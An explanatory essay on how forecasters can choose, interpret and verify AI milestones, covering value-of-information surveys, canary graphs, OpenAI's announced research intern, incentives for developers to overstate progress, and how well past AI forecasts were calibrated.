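If a forecaster can watch only a few milestones, they need a way to rank them. McCaslin and colleagues used value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to one question to improve their forecast of another. A question scores high only if an answer that would change the forecast a lot is also reasonably likely.

They measured the size of a change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a forecast that moves from p to q, it is:

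D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is zero if the forecast doesn't move. The value of information is its average over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(M) × D(P(S|M), P(S)) + P(not M) × D(P(S|not M), P(S))

Someone who is already nearly certain can't learn much from any question. To compare people fairly, McCaslin and colleagues divided each result by the most that person could gain, which is what they would gain from learning the final answer itself. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the question to remove. Here it is for three possible milestones, starting from a 20% forecast of success:

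| Milestone | Chance of reaching it | Forecast if reached | Forecast if missed | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The month-long project | 40% | 40% | 7% | 17% |
| An easy but necessary step | 95% | 21% | 0% | 2.3% |
| A spectacular surprise | 1% | 95% | 19% | 2.7% |

Nearly all the value of the easy milestone to the forecast comes from the small chance that the effort will miss it. A miss would make failure almost certain, but the effort will probably reach the milestone, which would be hardly any evidence of eventual success.

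To find good questions, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed each person for about an hour. They spent ten minutes explaining the method, asked for a forecast of extinction, and then asked for events at successive dates that were at least 10% likely and would raise that forecast a lot if they happened. They offered $1,000 for the best questions. The interviews produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers then chose thirteen for a survey that allowed about twenty minutes per question, and later added two more. For comparison, the same superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

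Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later questions, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant.

The ninefold result rests on seven or eight people's answers to each question, and one answer raises it substantially. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would shut large numbers of people out of important services by 2030, but said this would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. By those numbers, half of the risk of extinction involved this event, so the question removed 25% of their uncertainty. Without that answer, the average for the 2030 interview questions falls from 1.2% to about 0.8%, and the ratio falls from nine to about six.

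The comparison also favored the survey's interview questions, most of which had already passed a filter for informativeness. People on forecasting sites choose questions because they are fun or important in themselves, and the popular ones included AI playing chess and making films. So the study is reasonable evidence that deliberately looking for informative questions works better than not looking, but the figures of six or nine may be a poor guide to how much better.

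People also valued very different questions. The superforecasters expected that learning whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040 would reduce their uncertainty by only 0.14%, compared with 4.2% for a handful of experts. A team familiar with the experts' views had tried to predict which questions they would value. Among questions resolving by 2030, the experts tended to prefer the ones the team had ranked low, so a forecaster who wants an expert's view of a milestone has to ask for it.

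It can even be unclear whether a milestone should raise or lower the forecast. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered why the experts thought an alarming incident would make extinction more likely, when it might also frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that a similar group in their earlier project had expected deadlier incidents to lower the risk. Similarly, if OpenAI's agents began to outperform its own researchers, the company would be technically closer to its goal, but a government might also order it to stop, so P(S|M) has to include both effects.

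### Canaries

Some experts find it much easier to explain which achievements depend on which than to give probabilities. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a method for choosing milestones that needs only such explanations. They call these milestones canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

A group of experts lists the milestones that lead to a major event, then draws a causal graph with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would allow progress on the second. The canaries are the milestones that either have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks, meaning that every path to something important goes through them.

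To try this out, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about what was stopping machine learning from matching an average adult at economically useful thinking. They drew the arrows themselves, so the graph illustrates the method and doesn't represent the experts' agreed view. It gave three candidates:

- Representing the separate parts of a situation in a form that a system can recombine, which they thought would help with grammar, mathematics and forming concepts.
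- Flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned before.
- Recognising things that nobody can see directly, such as another person's intentions.

These show the method's main weakness for forecasting. Flexible memory has no date and no agreed test. Some people would say that an agent that keeps notes on its work already has it, and others that it doesn't come close.

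A forecaster also can't determine the strength of the evidence from a graph alone, because the graph doesn't give P(M|not S), the probability that an effort that will fail still reaches the milestone. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows may be basic skills that every serious company develops early, including those that later fail.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that new research can add arrows and turn an ordinary milestone into a canary. They would rather monitor a few false alarms than miss something important, which makes sense for a government deciding what to track. But a forecaster who raised their estimate at every false alarm would soon be far too optimistic.

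### What each method asks of an expert

| Method | What the expert has to do | Where it is most likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four probabilities and two likelihoods | Give six numbers for each milestone and resolve the conflicts | The chance of reaching the milestone may be far off |
| The METR pilot | Forecast once without assumptions and again for each hypothetical result | Medians can hide individuals who move in opposite directions |
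| Conditional Trees | Talk for an hour, then spend about twenty minutes rating each question | It takes a lot of work, and one extreme answer can dominate |
| Canaries | List milestones and draw arrows between them | It gives no probability and may pick steps that everyone reaches |

McCaslin and colleagues found that experts were willing to suggest milestones in interviews but much less keen to rate them in surveys afterwards, so they gave each expert only three or six survey questions. They also regretted not asking for P(M), the probability of reaching the milestone, during the interviews. The experts tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, and a quick estimate of P(M) would have caught many of them.

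A forecaster following OpenAI who has a few days could combine the methods. They might ask two or three researchers to draw a graph of what an automated researcher needs, pick the bottlenecks that OpenAI has not yet passed, and write a test for each. They would then need six numbers for perhaps three milestones rather than for thirty. They should write down all of them, including P(S|not M), before June 2027, because nobody will be able to check the forecast for the case that didn't happen.

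## Who decides that a milestone has been reached?

Even a well-written test needs someone to apply it. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the research intern as its goal, defined the term, taken the measurements and announced its own success on 6 September 2026, the day before the article appeared. OpenAI didn't mention any outside check. Forecasters therefore had a company's report that it had reached the milestone, which is weaker evidence than the milestone itself.

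### Three descriptions of an intern

OpenAI described the intern differently each time it came up:

| Date | Description | What would show that OpenAI had met it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Speeds up researchers noticeably, using a lot of computing power | Research going faster because of the agents |
| March 2026 | Works autonomously on a few specific research problems | Agents solving such problems without help |
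| September 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a person a few days | Agents finishing such tasks, with help allowed |

The March description comes from an MIT Technology Review interview with Pachocki. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven (2026) quoted OpenAI's plan for "an autonomous AI research intern" and explained this as a system that could take on a small number of problems by itself. By September, "under human direction" had replaced "autonomous" in the description.

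This looks like a lower standard, but OpenAI has a reasonable defence. "By itself" was Heaven's phrase. Pachocki told him that the company wanted a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days, which is close to the September definition. In the October livestream, Altman had spoken of an "intern-level AI research assistant", and an assistant normally takes direction. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* mentions that phrase alongside the new definition. But Altman also wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and the September definition doesn't require this.

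How far OpenAI still had to go in March is also somewhat uncertain. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki said that in a weekend AI could finish experiments that had once taken him a week to code, though he didn't trust it with complex design. If that was typical, OpenAI had nearly met the September definition six months early, and few forecasters should have been surprised when it claimed success.

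### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI offered four main kinds of evidence, none of which directly measures how much faster its research was going:

- **Running time.** By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked.
- **Spending.** The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.
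- **Experiments.** The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August since tracking began in January 2025.
- **Task success.** Between January and July, agents generally became more successful at tasks of several different lengths.

*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains that the first figure means 24.8 hours of agent running time per human workday, added up over many agents working at once. The total includes helpers that the agents started themselves. People can easily misread it as three extra researchers for each human one, but an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the figure as one that solves a problem in the same time. Spending has the same weakness because it measures what goes into the research, not its results.

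Experiments are closer to research output, and their number rose along with the use of Codex. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without Codex.

Task success is the most relevant measure. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. In over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person stepped in at least once. That is compatible with the September description but counts against the March one. These tasks were also shorter than the "few days" in either description. OpenAI's November figures, which count only unaided successes, are a better test of autonomy.

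A decline in requests for human technical support at OpenAI may be more convincing evidence, though it is less prominent. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had technical problems, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. Nobody was trying to reduce these numbers to meet a target, so they are less likely to be biased in the company's favor. However, they show only that agents are good at fixing technical problems.

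OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and expected research as a whole to speed up by less than the individual figures. It said the amount of code people write is easy to count but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how it relates to research progress. Success rates could be more useful but are difficult to develop and validate. But OpenAI also said the results fit many employees' impression that agents were meaningfully accelerating research. That impression is the most direct evidence in the announcement for the October description.

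### A dispute over one word

In October 2026, FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts, estimated a 43% chance that the announcement met a stricter version of the milestone. FutureSearch had lowered its estimate slightly because this version requires a system described as "autonomous".

A 43% chance that a milestone has already been reached reflects two kinds of uncertainty. Some of it is about facts, such as how often agents finish a problem lasting several days without help, and an outside evaluator could reduce it. The rest is about what "autonomous" means. Two people could watch the same agent work for a week, see a researcher correct it twice, and still disagree about whether it was autonomous.

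Forecasters can avoid some of this trouble by asking two separate questions about OpenAI's 2028 goal. The first is whether OpenAI will announce an automated researcher by the end of March 2028, which anyone can settle by reading the news. The second is whether a named judge will find that the system passes a written test. These events may have very different probabilities. Suppose OpenAI has a 25% chance of passing the test, would certainly announce a pass, and would announce success half the time if it fell short. The chance of an announcement is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. Someone who gives the announcement a 62.5% chance and someone who gives the test a 25% chance may therefore have the same view of the technology.

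### Updating on the report

The first worked example assumed that everyone could see whether a programme had reached its milestone. A programme that would succeed had a 0.9 chance of reaching it and one that would fail had a 0.45 chance, so the likelihood ratio was 2 and reaching the milestone raised the forecast of success from 25% to 40%.

Now suppose the forecaster sees only the developer's announcement. The developer always reports a real success, and reports an unreal one half the time. An unreal report need not be a lie, because people who have worked towards a vaguely defined goal for a year may sincerely think they have reached it. The chances of a report are:

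P(report|success) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

P(report|failure) = 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.725, or 1.31, so the announcement raises the forecast only from 25% to 30%. Most of the fall in the ratio comes from failing programmes, because they miss the milestone more often and so have more chances to report one they haven't reached.

The result depends on how often the developer claims success after a miss:

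| Chance of claiming success after a miss | Likelihood ratio of the report | Forecast after the report | Chance that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 40% | 100% |
| 10% | 1.80 | 38% | 93% |
| 25% | 1.57 | 34% | 84% |
| 50% | 1.31 | 30% | 72% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 25% | 56% |

If no report comes, the forecast drops to 5.7%, the same as after an observed miss, because a developer that always reports real successes stays silent only after a miss. A developer's habit of exaggerating therefore makes its reported successes weaker evidence, but its silence still lowers the forecast by just as much.

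The last column gives another way to do the calculation. If there is a 50% chance that success will be claimed after a miss, the report is 72% likely to be true, and 0.72 × 40% + 0.28 × 5.7% is again about 30%. A forecaster who has studied the details of an announcement can replace the 72% with their own figure. (Philosophers call this Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey, who worked out how to update on uncertain evidence.) Someone who defined the milestone strictly and accepted FutureSearch's 43% would get 0.43 × 40% + 0.57 × 5.7%, or about 20%.

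The forecast has fallen below the original 25% even though the company announced a success. Before the deadline, the forecaster gave the programme a 56% chance of reaching the milestone, but after reading the announcement they think there is only a 43% chance that it did. However, a 5.7% chance of final success is probably too low for a company that missed the strict version of the milestone and still built useful agents. If the chance is 15% instead, the forecast is about 26%, almost the same as before the announcement.

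Some milestones give companies the opposite incentive. A company that reports that its model has crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities may have to add safeguards before it can release the model, so it has some reason to delay the report. Google DeepMind has set such thresholds, including for the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and reports whether its models have crossed them. The documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both research thresholds as not reached, and FutureSearch gives a roughly 31% chance that the company will report crossing its alert threshold for this kind of research before the end of 2027. If a developer reports 70% of real crossings and never reports a false one, a report raises the forecast in the worked example to the full 40%. If there is no report, the forecast falls only to 15%, because the developer might have reached the milestone without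 reporting it.

### Making honest reports worthwhile

Economists have studied how an investor can get honest reports about progress that only the researcher can see. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) considers a project that needs two breakthroughs in sequence. Everyone can see the second, because it completes the project, but only the researcher knows whether the first has happened. The researcher can also secretly spend the money on something else. To show that false reporting is a real problem, the paper cites a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had encountered it.

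Suppose the investor sets a single deadline for the whole project. A researcher who still has no breakthrough near the deadline will stop trying, because making two in the time left is so unlikely. If each takes a year of work on average, the chance of making both is 9% with six months left and 0.3% with one month left. The investor would rather stop paying before the researcher gives up. But if the investor threatens to cut off anyone who hasn't reported a breakthrough by June, researchers without one will claim to have made one just before June and then waste the rest of the money.

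Green and Taylor show that the best contract uses a soft deadline. Until then, the investor pays without asking about progress. A researcher who reports a breakthrough at the soft deadline gets a fairly short, fixed time to finish. One who admits to having none goes on probation, during which the investor keeps paying but may end the project at any moment. If the researcher makes and reports the breakthrough during probation, they get the same fixed time to finish.

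Under this contract, researchers no longer gain by falsely claiming a breakthrough. A claim starts a short deadline, and a researcher who lied would need two breakthroughs before it instead of one, while an honest researcher on probation still has a chance to catch up. A researcher who has made the breakthrough has no reason to hide it, since staying on probation risks losing the funding. The investor also does better if reporting takes a little effort, or if the first stage is moderately harder than the second.

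A forecaster can ask how a false claim would hurt OpenAI, even without control over its contracts. OpenAI had already set March 2028 as the date for the next stage, so the September announcement didn't shorten the time the company had for it. The announcement also came in the month of the deadline, when a company that has fallen short is under the most pressure to claim success. But OpenAI's researchers knew what the agents could do and might have contradicted an obvious exaggeration, and the company published some unflattering figures about human help. Either 0% or 100% would be hard to defend as the chance that OpenAI would claim success after a miss.

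### Deadlines chosen to persuade

Companies often choose their own milestones, and can choose ones that help them keep their funding. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) studies a startup that wants an investor to keep funding it for as long as possible. The project has two stages, and is valuable to the investor only if both are complete by a final date. In this model, the startup decides what it will report and when, and must then follow that plan.

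If the project looks attractive enough, the startup promises to report only that the whole project is finished, and may delay that report to collect more money. It doesn't report on the milestone, because news of a missed milestone might lead the investor to stop funding the project. If the project looks less attractive, that promise isn't enough to get the investor to start funding it, so the startup also promises to tell the investor if it hasn't reached the milestone by an interim deadline. It sets that deadline as late as the investor will accept.

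For example, suppose each stage takes a year on average, the investor needs the whole project finished within two years, and a year of funding costs 43% of what success is worth. By Senkov's formulas, an investor who could see all the progress would give up after about seven months without a milestone, but the startup can set the interim deadline at about sixteen months. With that deadline, the investor expects to gain nothing on average from funding the project. If a year of funding cost only 40% of what success is worth, the startup could avoid an interim deadline.

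The choice of deadline affects how informative the milestone is. In this example, the startup has a 45% chance of completing the first stage within seven months and a 74% chance within sixteen. Meeting the later deadline is less surprising, and that deadline leaves only eight months for the second stage.

Senkov's result also suggests that a company that never promised to report on a milestone may say nothing because it doesn't need to persuade anyone. The drop to 5.7% in the earlier example therefore applies only when forecasters have good reason to expect a report.

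OpenAI doesn't fit the model very well. It scheduled the intern milestone for eleven months into a 29-month programme, which is not especially late. But it could still choose how to define the milestone because, unlike Senkov's startup, it hadn't committed to a definition.

### Training for the test

Publishing an exact test in advance prevents a company from redefining the milestone later, but it also lets the company prepare for that specific test. Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble the test's, and the answers to public tasks can end up in the training data by accident. Such leaks may partly explain why METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 fell when METR left out tasks with public solutions, although those tasks may also have been easier for other reasons.

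Preparation of this kind helps programmes that will fail more than those that will succeed, which would probably have passed anyway. Suppose it raises the chance of passing from 0.9 to 0.98 for programmes that will succeed, and from 0.45 to 0.85 for those that will fail. The likelihood ratio for a pass then falls from 2 to 1.15, so a pass raises a 25% forecast to only 28%. A miss lowers the forecast to about 4%, slightly further than it would have without preparation, because the programme has failed a test it had prepared for.

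A company can also get a good score by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. If each version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty versions will pass. Forecasters should ask how many versions a company tried. A second test with new tasks, given only to the version that passed, would rule out most lucky passes.

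Training for a test is harmless when the test is a fair sample of the work people want done. If the test consists of month-long projects on topics that outsiders choose after training ends, the company can prepare only by making its agents better at research in general. But such a test is expensive, and each project is useful only once because later models may learn from it.

### Milestones that outsiders can check

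Mathematics has a much better way to settle whether a milestone has been reached. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Nobody had to trust Anthropic, and the company couldn't have redefined a conjecture from 1859 to suit its result. The chance of a false success passing these checks is close to zero, so forecasters could treat the report as equivalent to reaching the milestone.

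But Lean can only check the proof, not how much of it the AI contributed. If the milestone were "an AI proves the conjecture without human guidance", people would have to rely on a participant's account. The same problem affects research automation, where the milestone is mostly about how much help the agents needed.

No single check covers everything in OpenAI's three descriptions of an intern, but outsiders could check parts of them:

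- **Rerunning results.** If agents find a way to train a model with half the computing power, anyone with enough chips can try it. This confirms the discovery, but not who made it.
- **Setting new tasks.** An outside group can write research tasks after the company has finished training a model, then watch the agents work. This tests autonomy directly, though only on the tasks that the group can afford to run and judge.
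- **Auditing records.** Outsiders can take a random sample of agent sessions and decide for themselves which ones succeeded and how often people helped. For a success rate near 50%, a sample of 100 sessions has a margin of error of about ten points, and a sample of 400 has a margin of about five.
- **Taking the agents away.** A company can choose some teams at random to work without agents for several weeks and compare their progress with that of the others. This comes closest to testing the October description, but OpenAI's researchers value their agents so highly that the company would probably find it very costly.

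METR's study at Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders examine its research from the inside and still remove much of the evidence from what they publish. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards automated research, but it also wants to protect security and proprietary information. An auditor could see confidential records and publish only the conclusions, but readers would then have to trust the auditor.

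A company that has reached its milestone has something to gain from an audit. If an audit would catch four out of five false claims in the worked example, the chance that a missed milestone is still credited as reached falls from 50% to 10%, and a confirmed claim raises the forecast to 38%, compared with 30% for an unaudited one. Companies may have good reasons to refuse an audit, such as the risk of leaks, so a refusal is only weak evidence that a claim is false. OpenAI would give forecasters more information by naming an outside judge and a written test for its automated researcher well before March 2028, because a company that expected to need a generous definition of the milestone would be less likely to do that.

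## Can these forecasts be calibrated?

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. People can only check this across a whole set of forecasts. An outside judge can settle whether OpenAI reached a milestone, but not whether a forecaster was right to give the company a 40% chance of final success, because that forecast is compatible with either result.

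The usual way to score a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### One programme, one result

Suppose one forecaster gives OpenAI's 2028 goal a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and the company fails. The first gave failure an 80% chance and the second gave it 40%, so the likelihood ratio is 2, and someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the first by two to one. Their Brier scores, 0.04 and 0.36, suggest a clearer win than this evidence supports. The goal can only be met or missed once, so there won't be a second result to add.

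Conditional forecasts are even harder to calibrate, because a forecaster can score one only if its condition comes true. Someone who forecasts a 40% chance of success if OpenAI's agents pass the month-long test, and 7% if they don't, will be able to score only one of the two forecasts. They can therefore never check the difference between them, which is what they most wanted to know about the milestone.

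The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public, has the same problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the panel with 339 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes one wave, in which experts forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for 2031. Their median forecast was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. At most one of these forecasts can be checked against the reported losses, and neither can be if progress falls between the two scenarios.

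Forecasts that assume nobody slows down on purpose, like the AI Futures Project's, can't be scored if somebody does. A forecast can itself cause a slowdown. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that a high estimate of some danger may lead people to act against it. Asking for the probability if nobody acts avoids that problem, but then nobody can score the answer.

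### How many forecasts it takes

Imagine a forecaster who has given 70% to many different events, and suppose such events really happen 85% of the time. If the 70% were right, the share that happened in a set of n independent forecasts would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). A common rule is to take a gap seriously once it reaches two standard errors. For a gap of 15 points, that means:

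2 × √(0.21 / n) = 0.15, so n = 0.84 / 0.0225 ≈ 37

Smaller errors take many more forecasts to detect. Distinguishing a true rate of 80% from a stated 70% takes 84 forecasts, and distinguishing 75% from 70% takes 336. Even for the 15-point gap between 85% and 70%, 37 forecasts is a minimum, because the observed share will fall below the two-standard-error threshold by chance about half the time. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that error, the forecaster needs about 66 resolved forecasts.

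Conditional forecasts require following even more programmes. If 40% of programmes reach a certain milestone, a forecaster has to follow about 93 of them to collect 37 results for "success if the milestone is reached".

All this assumes that the forecasts are independent, but AI milestones often share causes, so a forecaster who is wrong about one will probably be wrong about others. If every pair of results has the same correlation ρ, then n forecasts are worth only this many independent ones:

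n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, 37 forecasts provide about as much information as eight independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasts can never exceed ten (1/ρ). Even with a correlation of 0.02, it takes about 139 forecasts to match 37 independent ones.

Forecasters can get enough results to check their calibration by answering questions that resolve quickly and cover many subjects. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, for instance, reports forecasters' scores on 297 questions about events in the first five months of 2026. A forecaster who follows one AI programme through half a dozen milestones gets far fewer results, and has to rely on how other people have done on similar questions.

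### How forecasters have done on AI milestones

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how many years it would be before various tasks had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible for AI. Levermore (2023) checked 32 of these tasks six and a half years later. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of trying, so he used the researchers' forecasts for five and a half years. He estimated that they had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by that point, and he judged that ten had been achieved.

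The researchers' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Putting every date 1.5 times further away would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and putting every date 1.5 times closer would have worsened it to 0.29. So as a group, the researchers had the overall pace about right.

It is much less clear that they knew which tasks would come first. Levermore rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability in the survey, which gives three groups:

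| Forecast as scored | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| 50% | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 90% | 1 | 1 (100%) |

A Brier score splits into parts that separate the two questions:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + f(1 − f)

Here f is the share of all events that happened, in this case 10/32. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and f, so it is large if the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. For the 2016 survey, the sum is 0.018 − 0.021 + 0.215, or about 0.21.

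Giving every task the same 31% chance would have scored 0.215, almost as well as the experts, though choosing that figure would have required knowing in advance how many tasks AI would achieve. Nearly three quarters of the measured discrimination comes from one task, winning the World Series of Poker. The rounding is unfair to the experts, since a forecast of nearly 50% could count as 10%, and Levermore thought his simplifications had made the score 5–10% worse. He also shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks and got a score of 0.31, which is worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles. The experts therefore had some idea of the order, but 32 tasks are too few to tell how much.

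Levermore made these judgments himself, and his 90% range for the number of tasks achieved ran from 7 to 15. If the true number were 15, the experts would look much too cautious. Their answers also depended on how the question was worded. The median answer was ten years when the question was when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty hit, but the median was 27.5% when the question was how likely this was within ten years. Anyone scoring the experts on that task has to decide which answer to count as their forecast.

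Later groups did underestimate AI. In *Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament**, the subject is a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups had given these probabilities to the results that AI went on to achieve:

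| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts', a likelihood ratio of 65 in favour of the experts. But all four results came largely from the same rapid improvement in language models. If that improvement was a single surprise, the ratio is between 2 and 4, the same as for each result on its own.

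The climate questions are another reason for caution about the experts' lead. Both groups overestimated how fast green technology would advance, the experts by more. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts in each field may simply have expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had resolved.

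In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than individuals but still didn't beat trend extrapolation. This gives some support to starting from a measured trend, although many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on those.

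Sempere warns that predicting no change works until something big happens, and even then the Brier score penalizes it only slightly. Suppose a breakthrough has a 2% chance each year and happens once in fifty years. A forecaster who said 2% every year would score 0.0196, while one who ruled out the breakthrough by saying 0% every year would score 0.0200, only 0.0004 worse.

### One year ahead

People who follow AI closely have forecast benchmark results quite well over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people.

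| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
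| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of the benchmark gains became visible while the survey was still open, when OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to 71.7%. Still, the median forecast was very close on two of the five benchmarks and badly wrong on only one. Four of the five results were above the median forecast. If results were equally likely to fall on either side, at least four would land above it about 19% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the group was too cautious about benchmarks.

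The group's revenue forecasts were much further off. The $4.7 billion starting point included an out-of-date figure for OpenAI, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas actual revenue grew almost fivefold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings went up. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. A company can also make a forecast impossible to score by changing its own milestones. This happened with a fourth question, about persuasion, when OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

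Epoch AI suggests that people are worse at forecasting real-world effects partly because they have less data to extrapolate from. Whether OpenAI's automated researcher will succeed is closer to a question about real-world effects. The project has no long series of past scores, and OpenAI can still change what counts as success.

### How far the expert panel moved

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel hasn't run long enough for a proper calibration test, but its early results resemble those of the 2022 tournament. The panel's *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that in late summer 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these seven famous problems in mathematics, fourteen months after the survey closed.

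Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so this doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated. Some of them were also cautious for a reason unrelated to AI, since the prize's rules require at least two years between publication and an award. If a question depends on the award, the proof came too late to count for 2027. The experts who doubted that current AI could do creative mathematics at all have more to reconsider.

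The panel was also too cautious about METR's time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026, panelists predicted the length of the longest tasks that any AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

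The median expert also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. By November, METR put the 50% horizon of the newest models at about a work week. If these models' 80% horizon is about a fifth of their 50% horizon, as it was for Mythos Preview, it has already reached about eight hours.

The same wave repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of people stayed within one point of their first answer, but after the same nine months of public news, 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

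These small average rises could be an ordinary response to good news for AI. But a well-calibrated group can't expect its forecasts to keep moving in the same direction, so if the averages keep rising, the panelists have been too slow to update.

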